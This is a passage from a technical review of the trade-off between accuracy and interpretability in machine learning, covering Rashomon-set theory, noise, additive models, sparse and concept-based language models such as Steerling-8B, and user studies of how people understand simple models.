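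The Rashomon set of a model family contains every model whose training error is within θ of the lowest in the family. If the lowest error is 0.14 and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model with an error of up to 0.15. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that belongs to this set.

Their first theorem assumes that the simple family contains at least one model whose true error is within γ of the best in the complex family. It then bounds the gap between the lowest training error in the simple family and the best true error in the complex one. For example, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees with up to four levels of questions and 20 yes-or-no inputs. With 10,000 cases and γ = 0.01, the lowest training error among these trees will, with 95% probability, be between 0.049 below and 0.022 above the best true error of the complex family. This is useful if the assumption holds, but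 whether the approximation error rises by no more than γ is the point in dispute.

To show when the guarantee might hold, they imagine that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 gives at least a 99% chance that the guarantee holds. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models. They acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models this way, and use the random sample as a stand-in for simple models that are spread evenly among the complex ones.

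The ratios in real problems are far smaller. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results in which even large Rashomon sets made up about 10⁻³⁷% of the family. A random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to be likely to include a good one, far more than the number of small trees above. If simple models are often accurate, it must be because a set of them is more likely to include a good model than a random sample of the same size.

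Another theorem replaces the random sample with two conditions:

1. **The loss is smooth.** If two models' outputs differ by at most δ, their losses on any case differ by at most K × δ, for some fixed K. The loss must also have an upper limit.
2. **The simple models cover the good ones.** Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ.

The ball of radius δ around a good model contains all models within distance δ of it. Every such ball contains a simple model. If several balls fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, the set contains at least that many simple models. A larger set has room for more balls, and so for more simple models.

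The two conditions alone imply that some simple model has a loss at most K × δ higher than that of the best complex model, even if there are few other good models. With K = 1 and δ = 0.02, the loss rises by at most 0.02. A large Rashomon set adds a wider choice of simple models. It also helps when the loss changes more slowly than the worst case allows, because a rougher approximation is then good enough.

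Both conditions can fail. Squared error meets the first if the outcomes and forecasts are bounded, but the log score does not, because its penalty has no upper limit. The second is hard to meet when there are many inputs. Semenova and colleagues quote a bound on the error from approximating a smooth function by a constant on each cell of a fixed grid. With N cells and p inputs, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/p), so with 10 inputs, halving it takes 1,024 times as many cells. A tree can place its splits better than a fixed grid does, but a readable tree has only a few leaves.

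They say most of these conditions are not easy to verify, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several different algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same data, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

### How noise helps simple models

Some outcomes are hard to predict even from very good data. Whether a patient recovers depends partly on chance, so two patients with the same records can have different outcomes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that this leads to simpler models in four steps:

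1. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Training error therefore becomes a worse guide to error on new cases.
3. The analyst notices this in cross-validation and switches to a simpler family.
4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler family, so an even simpler one may also do well.

Suppose that chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. A model that would have been wrong in 10% of cases is now wrong in 26% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), and a simpler model that would have been wrong in 13% is now wrong in 27.8%. The difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.8, while the variance of the first model's errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so the difference is harder to detect. If the estimation errors in the crossover example stayed the same, the crossover would move from 800 cases to about 2,200.

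*Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning* (Boner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) expresses this effect as a penalty. If noise reverses each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ, a model's error e becomes (1 − 2ρ)e + ρ. The last term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Minimising the noisy error plus λ per leaf is therefore equivalent to minimising the clean error plus λ/(1 − 2ρ) per leaf. With λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2, the effective penalty is 0.0167, so an extra leaf has to correct 1.67 cases in a hundred instead of one, measured on the clean outcomes.

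They also prove that the best model under noise is either as complex as before, with the same clean error, or simpler, with a higher clean error. How much the higher error matters depends on the source of the noise. If chance decides whether patients recover, the hospital cares about the actual outcomes, and the simpler model is only 0.018 worse. If clerks have entered 20% of the outcomes wrongly, the hospital cares about the correct outcomes, and the simpler model is still 0.03 worse, though the errors in the records make the difference harder to detect.

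*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) describes a neural network that identifies phases of matter from experimental data. A stronger penalty removed the network's more complex branches but barely changed its accuracy. The paper attributes this to the Rashomon effect and notes that noisier data tend to allow more equally good models. Boner and colleagues also list trees with four to ten leaves that match the accuracy of opaque models on eight recidivism and credit data sets.

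### Where the argument fails

Rudin (2025) claims in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally do not occur together. Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems and to simple families that can approximate complex ones well. In image recognition and language processing, outcomes are not noisy (a photograph of a chair always shows a chair), and very complex neural networks dominate. This fits the theory of Dziugaite and colleagues, because a problem without noise can have a nearly perfect model in the full family, and estimation error can then fall at the faster rate.

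Even in noisy problems, the third of the four steps depends on the analyst's choice. An analyst whose tree overfits can switch to a smaller tree or average hundreds of large ones, as a random forest does. Averaging also reduces the effect of noise, but it produces a model that nobody can follow. Noise is therefore a reason to avoid a single large tree, but that doesn't mean a small tree will match the best ensemble.

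Simple models may also be unable to approximate the right answer. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) prove that one of three cases must hold for any target and any sufficiently simple set of questions. In the first, there is some distribution of the data for which decision trees built from those questions cannot get arbitrarily close to the target. In the second, trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but the required accuracy alone does not determine a limit on their depth. In the third, trees of one fixed depth are enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

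All three cases occur if the safe patients are those whose two blood measurements, plotted against each other, fall inside a circle. A decision tree that splits only on the first measurement can't separate patients who differ only in the second. A tree that splits on weighted sums of both can cut the plane along any straight line and approximate the circle as closely as we like, but it needs more cuts the closer patients lie to the edge. If no patients lie within a certain distance outside the circle, a polygon drawn in that gap separates the groups perfectly. Eight sides are enough if the gap is 10% of the radius, and 23 if it is 1%.

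The theorem turns a vague hope for a small tree into an either-or question. A tree of the fixed depth may still be too large for a person to read, since Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth is finite.

Having many good models doesn't ensure that any of them is small. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that large neural networks with the same performance can differ in how they work internally. Its method uses this freedom to train language models whose parts are easier to interpret, but the models are still large.

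The Rashomon effect also limits what a reader can learn from a simple model. According to *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), when the Rashomon ratio is large, the model an analyst gets reflects random variation in the data instead of a stable pattern. If one accurate tree splits on age and another splits on blood pressure, a doctor who sees only the first may wrongly conclude that blood pressure doesn't matter.

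A restriction can affect a model's privacy and resistance to attack, as well as its accuracy on ordinary cases. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sparse tree reveals less about its training data, because the information it can carry grows roughly in proportion to its number of leaves. But a short rule list is easy to attack. If the first rule is to refuse a loan to anyone with a certain characteristic, an attacker can get any applicant refused by changing that entry alone. Hsu and colleagues suggest keeping other models from the Rashomon set in reserve, so that a bank could switch to one the attack does not affect. They also warn that each additional model an attacker sees reveals more about the training data.

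### The cost in computing time

A restriction can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with three-term formulas, which are sets of three rules, called terms. For example, a hospital might admit patients who are over 60 and smoke, who have diabetes and high blood pressure, or who have had a stroke and have an irregular heartbeat.

Even if some three-term formula fits every case, so that the restriction does not reduce accuracy in principle, no algorithm can reliably find an accurate three-term formula in polynomial time unless RP = NP. RP is a class of yes-or-no problems that computers can solve quickly with the help of random choices, and most computer scientists believe that it does not include every problem in NP.

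The problem becomes easy if the answer may take a different form. The hospital's formula is equivalent to a list of eight conditions that must all be true. Each condition joins one part from each term with "or", for example "over 60, or has diabetes, or has had a stroke". To learn such a list, an algorithm can start with every possible combination of three parts and cross out those that are false for any patient who should get a "yes". With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 40 possible parts, since each input can be true or false. That gives 40³, or 64,000, combinations, which a computer can check quickly.

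The new form is harder to read. Terms with five parts each lead to 125 conditions instead of eight, and the algorithm may keep many more that happen to fit the data. Learning the new form may also take more data. In the limits that Dziugaite and colleagues quote, doubling the number of inputs doubles the number of cases needed to learn a three-term formula but multiplies the number for the longer form by eight. The readable form needs less data but more computing.

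An algorithm that stops at a mediocre tree can make the whole family of small trees seem inaccurate. Rudin argues that Breiman misjudged trees in this way when he gave them an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. The B was based on CART, which chooses splits one at a time without optimising the whole tree. According to Rudin, newer methods can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

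Heile and colleagues note that finding even one optimal tree is still NP-hard, so this speed is not guaranteed for every data set. Their algorithm, PRAXIS, looks for the whole Rashomon set of small trees. It tries each possible split, quickly estimates how good the completed tree could be, and drops the split if the estimate falls outside the margin. The running time is proportional to the number of trees in the set times a polynomial in the size of the data. In their tests, the algorithm regularly recovered almost the whole set, though it can miss a good tree if it underestimates how good that tree could be. A hospital could search the resulting list for a tree that uses only inputs its doctors trust.

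## What restricted models lose in practice

Researchers have to measure how much accuracy a restricted model loses, because theory does not determine it. The measurements described so far covered only a few data sets each. The stroke rule list had an AUC 0.018 below a random forest's, and the small trees of Afrabandpey and colleagues had errors ranging from no higher than a random forest's to a third higher. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 cover far more data sets, and others examine language models.

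### Additive models on tables of data

Many recent studies evaluate additive models, which fit one curve for each input and sometimes one surface for each pair of inputs. The studies usually compare these models with gradient-boosted trees, which add small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Popular implementations include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

Kruschel and colleagues, in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with five opaque ones (random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost and two neural networks) on 20 data sets, half for regression and half for binary classification. The additive models were competitive in accuracy, according to the summary in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026). The additive models also scored better on six measures of interpretability, including sparsity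 and smoothness. All six describe the model's structure and do not test what a reader can do with it.

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested their own additive model on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 data sets. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on both regression and classification, with results comparable to those of the three boosted-tree methods above. Its rank does not measure how much less accurate it was than the leading methods. The model is also hard to read as a whole because it considers every pair of inputs. With 20 inputs, it has 20 curves and up to 190 surfaces. A version without pairs performed worse, and adding terms for three inputs at a time did not significantly improve results in early experiments.

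They then tested the models on cases unlike the training data. From each of 40 regression data sets they held out a compact region as the test set, much as a hospital might have to make forecasts for patients in their fifties after seeing only younger and older ones. They used a procedure to search for regions where the models predicted poorly. The additive model's performance dropped less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006). They credit its smooth curves, but they had switched off the penalty on roughness, so any smoothness must come from the type of curve. They conclude in the abstract that the additive model outperforms LightGBM under such shifts, but a smaller drop in performance does not by itself mean a lower error.

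### Where a gap remains

An additive model built from one-input curves and pairwise terms cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once. Suppose three independent conditions each affect half of all patients, and a patient recovers exactly when an odd number of them are present. Knowing whether a patient has any one or two of the conditions doesn't help predict recovery, so the best such model always forecasts a probability of 0.5. A decision tree with eight leaves, one for each combination of conditions, predicts every case correctly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many inputs dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

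*FlagGAM* (2026) describes a model that adds up simple rules, each about a single input. The model outperformed a linear model on three housing and wine datasets, but it still did worse than tree ensembles and more flexible additive models on two of them, California Housing and Wine Quality. Part of the gap on California Housing may arise because a house's location depends on latitude and longitude together, while each rule uses only one input. Combining the rules with a random forest instead of a sum brought classification accuracy close to that of the strongest tree-based methods, but readers could no longer follow how the rules were combined, even though each rule was still readable.

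The evidence on sample size is weaker than theory might suggest. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found that in the early to mid-2000s the more accurate method depended partly on the size of the data set and the complexity of the network. In recent studies, none of the characteristics it examined had a statistically significant association with the difference in accuracy. The more accurate method could still change with sample size in a particular problem, since published studies differ in much more than their number of records.

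Part of an apparent accuracy gap can also come from choosing the wrong interpretable model. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification data sets. They tuned each method systematically, which took more than 700,000 training runs. Two methods consistently led in regression: explainable boosting machines, which are additive models fitted by boosting, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. A modeller who tries only linear regression could blame interpretability for a loss of accuracy that another interpretable model would avoid.

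In classification, the methods had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a data set did not predict which would do best, so the practical course is to try several. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for small models, including GOSDT, which finds optimal sparse trees, took much longer to train. They tested no opaque models, so their results can help in choosing among readable models but do not measure the accuracy lost by requiring one. Most evidence on Bayesian tree search has the same limitation. Sullivan and colleagues, for example, found that their most probable trees matched or beat other single trees, but this gives little information about how far either falls behind a boosted ensemble.

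### Language models with very few connections

A ten-leaf decision tree is too simple to write computer programs, so researchers who want readable language models restrict the inside of a neural network instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of the network's weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They lowered the number kept until about one weight in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

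The researchers trained the networks on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform it with the activity of everything else fixed at its average. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct option a probability of about 86%. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense networks that predicted code equally well.

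The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. Another circuit computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a small number of connections. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense networks of similar ability.

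The sparse networks' main drawback was that they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of parameters fixed, making the weights sparser also reduced accuracy. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights were both more accurate and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They consider it unlikely that such networks will ever match the most capable models.

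Even so, people understand only parts of the network. The team studied three circuits by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The main components of the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team left out other components with another 1,217 connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense networks. That makes the parts easier to study, but a person would still have to put millions of them together to understand the whole network.

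### Making predictions pass through concepts

A concept bottleneck model first computes concepts, which are properties that people have words for, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. To recognise a cat, it might look for whiskers and a tail. The concepts rarely contain all the information the task requires, so accuracy falls. Many designs therefore add a side channel, also called a residual, that passes other information directly to the prediction step.

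Debot and Marra (2025) write in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that the more a model relies on its side channel, "the more accurate but less interpretable it becomes". In the extreme case, a single number in the side channel could contain the answer. Even if the last step were a simple weighted sum that anyone could read, the explanation would amount to "it is a cat because this number is high".

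A side channel can also make up for a last step that is too simple. A last step that is a weighted sum cannot express an "exclusive or" rule, so the model has to use its side channel even though the concepts determine the answer completely.

To measure this reliance, Debot and Marra replace the side channel with a value unrelated to the case and count how often the answer stays the same, which they call the Sidechannel Independence Score. In their example, the score is 60% on 1,000 test cases. They give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives 56% to 64%. They found that existing models score poorly when trained only for accuracy, and that penalizing use of the side channel improves the score substantially.

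### Steerling-8B

*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, applies this design to a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model splits its internal state into three parts. One comes from about 33,700 named concepts, one from about 101,200 concepts the model discovered during training, and the rest is a residual. The three parts always add up to the original state, so the concept layer blocks no information while the residual is on. Training pushes information into the concepts by penalising a large residual and by switching the residual off at random.

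Guide Labs' description of the cost has changed slightly. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, announced that they had reached this size "without sacrificing performance". The technical report from June 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a small, fixed cost that does not grow with scale. It compares Steerling-8B with small open models from 2023 to early 2025. Here are three of its seven tests, with the average over all seven:

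| Model | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

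The other six models average 57.8, about 6 points more than Steerling-8B, and used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling-8B is ahead of two of them only because of GSM8K. Without that test its average would be 52.9, behind LLaMA 2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek at 54.6. Steerling-8B's GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after a final stage of training on data that included more mathematics. Because the models differ in training data and computing, it is impossible to tell from this table how much accuracy Steerling-8B loses by using concepts.

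In a better test, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. Loss fell slightly faster with added computing in the models that had the layer, which would mean the gap narrows with scale. But the report attributes this at least partly to the smallest models, which were handicapped because the concept layer took up most of their parameters. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these runs, so the claim of a fixed penalty at its size is an extrapolation.

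Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in an experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the version trained without a residual from the start levelled off at a HellaSwag score of about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version with one. Guessing gives 0.25. One possible explanation is that the residual carries information early in training, before the concepts are good enough to carry it, and that randomly switching off the residual later moves most of that information into the concepts.

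Those concepts include the discovered ones, which have no human label to begin with. Guide Labs' measure of how much the model relies on concepts, which was 87.6% after the final stage of training, combines named and discovered concepts. It also counts contributions that cancel each other out. For example, if the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the measure is 10/11, or 91%, although the residual accounts for the whole net effect.

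Barbiero and colleagues examined the named concepts separately and found that about 500 of them, or 1.5%, accounted for nearly all the directions in which the model's internal state could change. That is still too many for a person to follow. When they kept only the 16 most active, the model's predictions got worse.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of model design?

Barbiero and colleagues argue in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (June 2026) that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design", and that one model can be both fully accurate and fully interpretable. The paper derives interpretability from three premises about the user.

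Their argument begins by accepting that a restriction loses information. Let Z be everything the model knows about a case, C the concepts computed from it, Ŷ the prediction of the best readable model that uses those concepts, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose half the objects in a set of pictures are apples and half are tomatoes, and texture always shows which is which. The picture then contains one bit of information about the answer. If the only concept is "large", which applies to three quarters of the apples and one quarter of the tomatoes, the concept contains just 0.19 bits. The other 0.81 bits are lost, and the best forecast from size is right only 75% of the time.

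They add that the first inequality is strict whenever the family of readable models does not contain the best predictor, but this is not always true. Suppose a concept is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the answer is its square, so 0, 1 or 4. The best straight line predicts −1/3, 5/3 and 11/3. All three are wrong, but they differ from one another, so each still identifies the answer and no information is lost. A loss of accuracy that shows up in squared error or the log score can therefore leave mutual information unchanged.

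To recover the lost information, Barbiero and colleagues add a residual to the readable part and impose two conditions:

- **Isolation.** The residual must not affect how the readable part learns. If both train together, a residual that sees texture may solve the task quickly, and the part that uses size and roundness stops improving. They prevent this by training the readable part on its own errors and letting the residual learn only what is left over.
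- **Consistency.** Changing a concept must have the same effect on the full model's score as on the readable part's. If making an object less round lowers one score by 0.5, it must lower the other by 0.5 too.

They tested this on small language models with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The models used 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and their training text was based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

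| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 4.21 million | Lowest |
| Concepts only | 4.92 million | More than 10 times the opaque model's |
| Concepts and an unrestricted residual | 9.78 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's |
| Design based on Steerling | 6.07 million | Within a small factor of the opaque model's |
| Concepts and a residual with both conditions | 6.02 million | Lowest of the four concept models |
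| The same model with its residual off | – | Similar to concepts only |

A tenfold increase in perplexity adds 2.3 nats to the loss per token. On average, the model limited to concepts assigned the actual next token less than a tenth of the probability that the opaque model assigned it. According to the abstract, the new models match opaque ones, but in the results section a residual closes only "most of" the gap. The best concept model also had 43% more parameters than the opaque one.

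The last row of the table shows that switching the residual off brings back almost all of the lost accuracy problem, so the recovered accuracy comes from the part of the model that people cannot interpret. With the residual on, the model also breaks the paper's second premise, that the output depends only on concepts. Marra, who co-wrote the June paper, had described the same tension in work with Debot eight months earlier.

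The paper responds that the readable part stays intact. Because of isolation, switching the residual off gives the same readable model that training on concepts alone would have produced. The full model also responds to changes in the concepts much as the readable part does. In the experiment, an unrestricted residual reduced the average effect of changing a concept to about a third of its size in the model limited to concepts. With the two conditions, the effect was about twice as large as with the unrestricted residual, and it was the same whether the residual was on or off.

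This improves on an ordinary residual, which can leave the concepts with little influence. But a consistent response to changes does not make the forecast interpretable. Suppose the readable part gives a patient a score of 1, equivalent to a 73% chance of recovery, and the residual subtracts 3. The full model's score is then −2, a 12% chance. If the patient also smokes, both scores fall by 0.5, giving 62% and 8%. Consistency holds exactly, but the readable part predicts recovery while the full model predicts the opposite, and the concepts cannot explain the difference.

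Design therefore affects how much a residual damages the readable part, but it cannot remove the loss from restricting a model to a vocabulary that omits relevant information. Better concepts could reduce that loss, though a longer list is harder to follow. Even with 623 concepts, the step from concepts to tokens has more than 1.2 million weights. That step is linear, so it meets the third premise, but no reader could keep track of so many weights.

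The most practical use of such a model may be to show both forecasts. If they agree, a doctor can base the decision on the concepts. If they differ, the doctor knows that the full model relied on something the concepts do not cover. The hospital would know from Debot and Marra's score how often to expect such differences.

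## Whether people understand simpler models better

Giving up accuracy for a simpler model makes sense only if people understand the simpler model better. Definitions by size assume that they do, as do the priors and penalties built on them. Researchers have tested this assumption by measuring four outcomes:

- whether people can predict the model's output
- how long they take
- whether they notice the model's mistakes
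- which model they prefer

People can get better at working out what a model forecasts while getting worse at noticing when the forecast is wrong, though studies often treat these as one ability. For example, a doctor may quickly work out what a three-leaf tree forecasts and still not notice that the forecast is wrong for an unusual patient.

### Predicting the output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception,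 the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

In the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. The group that saw the coefficients of the two-input model came closest. The reported test statistics imply that this group's average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other three groups, which is a large effect. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave a similar result. But the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even the people who saw no coefficients.

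Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, found the same tendency with 1,000 participants. They counted the operations needed to run a model on one case. People made more mistakes as this count rose, both when working out the model's output and when saying how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

A larger experiment complicates this result. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people to predict how 25 algorithms would rank social media posts. Nobody told the participants how their algorithm worked. They looked at a ranked feed, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

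Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's output well only when the algorithm used a concept that comes readily to mind, formed a single idea, and applied that idea as the person would. Participants averaged 85% accuracy on the five algorithms that met all three conditions, with at least 79.6% on each, and 54% on the other twenty. One of the five ranked posts by writing quality, as judged by the large language model GPT-4o. Ranking posts by their number of first-person pronouns is a far simpler computation, but participants predicted that ranking little better than chance.

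This does not contradict the apartment experiments, because the successful group in those experiments could read the model. Anyone told to count pronouns could easily predict that ranking. Participants who gave a completely correct description of their algorithm predicted 97.5% of the rankings. A small model is easy to apply once people know what it is, but they may not recognise it from its behaviour.

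Popowski and colleagues also found that 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with a description that matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Someone who believed a feed ranked posts by retweets could do well even if it ranked them by likes, since popular posts tend to have many of both. This is a problem for definitions of interpretability based on prediction, because a person can predict a model's output correctly on ordinary cases for the wrong reason.

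Computed scores can be a poor substitute for tests with people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted a model's output using explanations that marked the part of a time series the model relied on. The researchers moved some of the marks away from the correct place, but differences in correctness did not necessarily change how well people predicted the output. The study concerns explanations, not model size, but a count of leaves is also a computed score and may not match what people can do.

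### Speed

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity slow people down in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They handwrote sets of rules about which meals or medicines suit various aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked whether a given one was right, or decided whether a change in the facts would affect whether a given one was right. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed results from 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

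The table shows how many seconds each addition cost people who answered correctly.

| Addition | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.01 | 1.17 |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.57 | 2.35 |
| One more new concept | 5.88 | 6.04 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.88 | 1.90 |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. The number of concepts had a statistically significant effect in both versions, the number of lines in only one, and repetition in neither. The paper's text and table differ on which version showed the effect of lines. An earlier account of this work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also reports that repetition mattered much less than new concepts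 or extra lines.

Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination each time than when the rules defined it once as a concept and then referred to it by name. They had expected the opposite. This matters when simplicity is measured by counting leaves, because a combined input, such as the number of risk factors, can shrink a tree but also gives the reader another concept to learn. The delay may be shorter for readers who already know the concept, but the experiment did not test this.

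None of these additions significantly affected accuracy, unlike in the study by Slack and colleagues. One likely reason is that Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people could take longer over hard questions instead of getting them wrong. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, who were the most likely to make mistakes.

Extra material also slowed people down in a medical setting. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants used a clinical decision-support system that gave no explanation, a textual or visual explanation, or both. The time per case rose from 36.0 seconds with no explanation to 43.1 seconds with both. Whether the explanation was correct had no significant effect on the time.

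### Spotting errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people could spot a model's errors, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. Participants saw this price and then gave their own estimate. If seeing a model's coefficients helps people catch its mistakes, participants who saw them should have given estimates further from the model's price than those who didn't.

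In three of the four experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the wrong price than people who did not. The table gives the difference between the two groups, calculated from the reported test statistics. A positive number means that those who saw the coefficients stayed closer.

| Experiment | Participants | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
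| 2: Scaled-down prices | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: Own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4: No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

These effects are modest. A difference of 0.35 means that if we randomly picked one person who saw the coefficients and one who did not, the first would stay closer to the wrong price about 60% of the time. Using a model with fewer inputs seemed to do little to protect people from this mistake.

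Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. The third experiment fits this explanation, because its participants estimated every price before they saw the model. The fourth tested it directly by warning half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, the difference disappeared. For an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the difference from 0.35 to 0.16, which was no longer statistically significant.

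A hospital could apply both remedies by asking doctors for their own forecast first and by flagging unusual patients. The result still gives some reason to doubt that doctors will catch a mistyped age just because they can read the model. But the participants were not experts, and they had little time with an unfamiliar model.

Readable coefficients did help the researchers, who designed the misleading apartment after noticing how much bathrooms added to the model's predicted price. Someone who reviews a model before a hospital adopts it is in a similar position, and may benefit from a small model even if a doctor judging one patient does not.

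### Preference

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports five experiments, with 390 participants in total, on how plausible people find rules, meaning how likely they are to accept a rule as an explanation. The first experiment used 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the shorter rule classified a mushroom as edible because of its smell, while the longer rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and brown spores.

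They measured the relationship between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is none. Longer rules were more plausible for mushrooms (τ = 0.37) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for traffic accidents (0.05) or films (−0.01), so shorter rules had no advantage on any of the four topics. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules, so something about those rules other than their length may explain it.

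Part of the preference for longer rules came from misunderstanding the word "and". In a rule, it means that a case must meet both conditions, whereas in everyday English "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group. When Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on this point, the preference disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

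In another experiment, participants saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. They preferred rules with a higher success rate (τ = 0.24) but paid no attention to the number of films (τ = −0.08). One pair compared a rule that was right for 52% of 995 films with one that was right for 53% of 55, a much less reliable figure. Large trees divide the data into small leaves, which often have extreme success rates by chance. People who judge rules this way may therefore find a large tree more convincing than they should.

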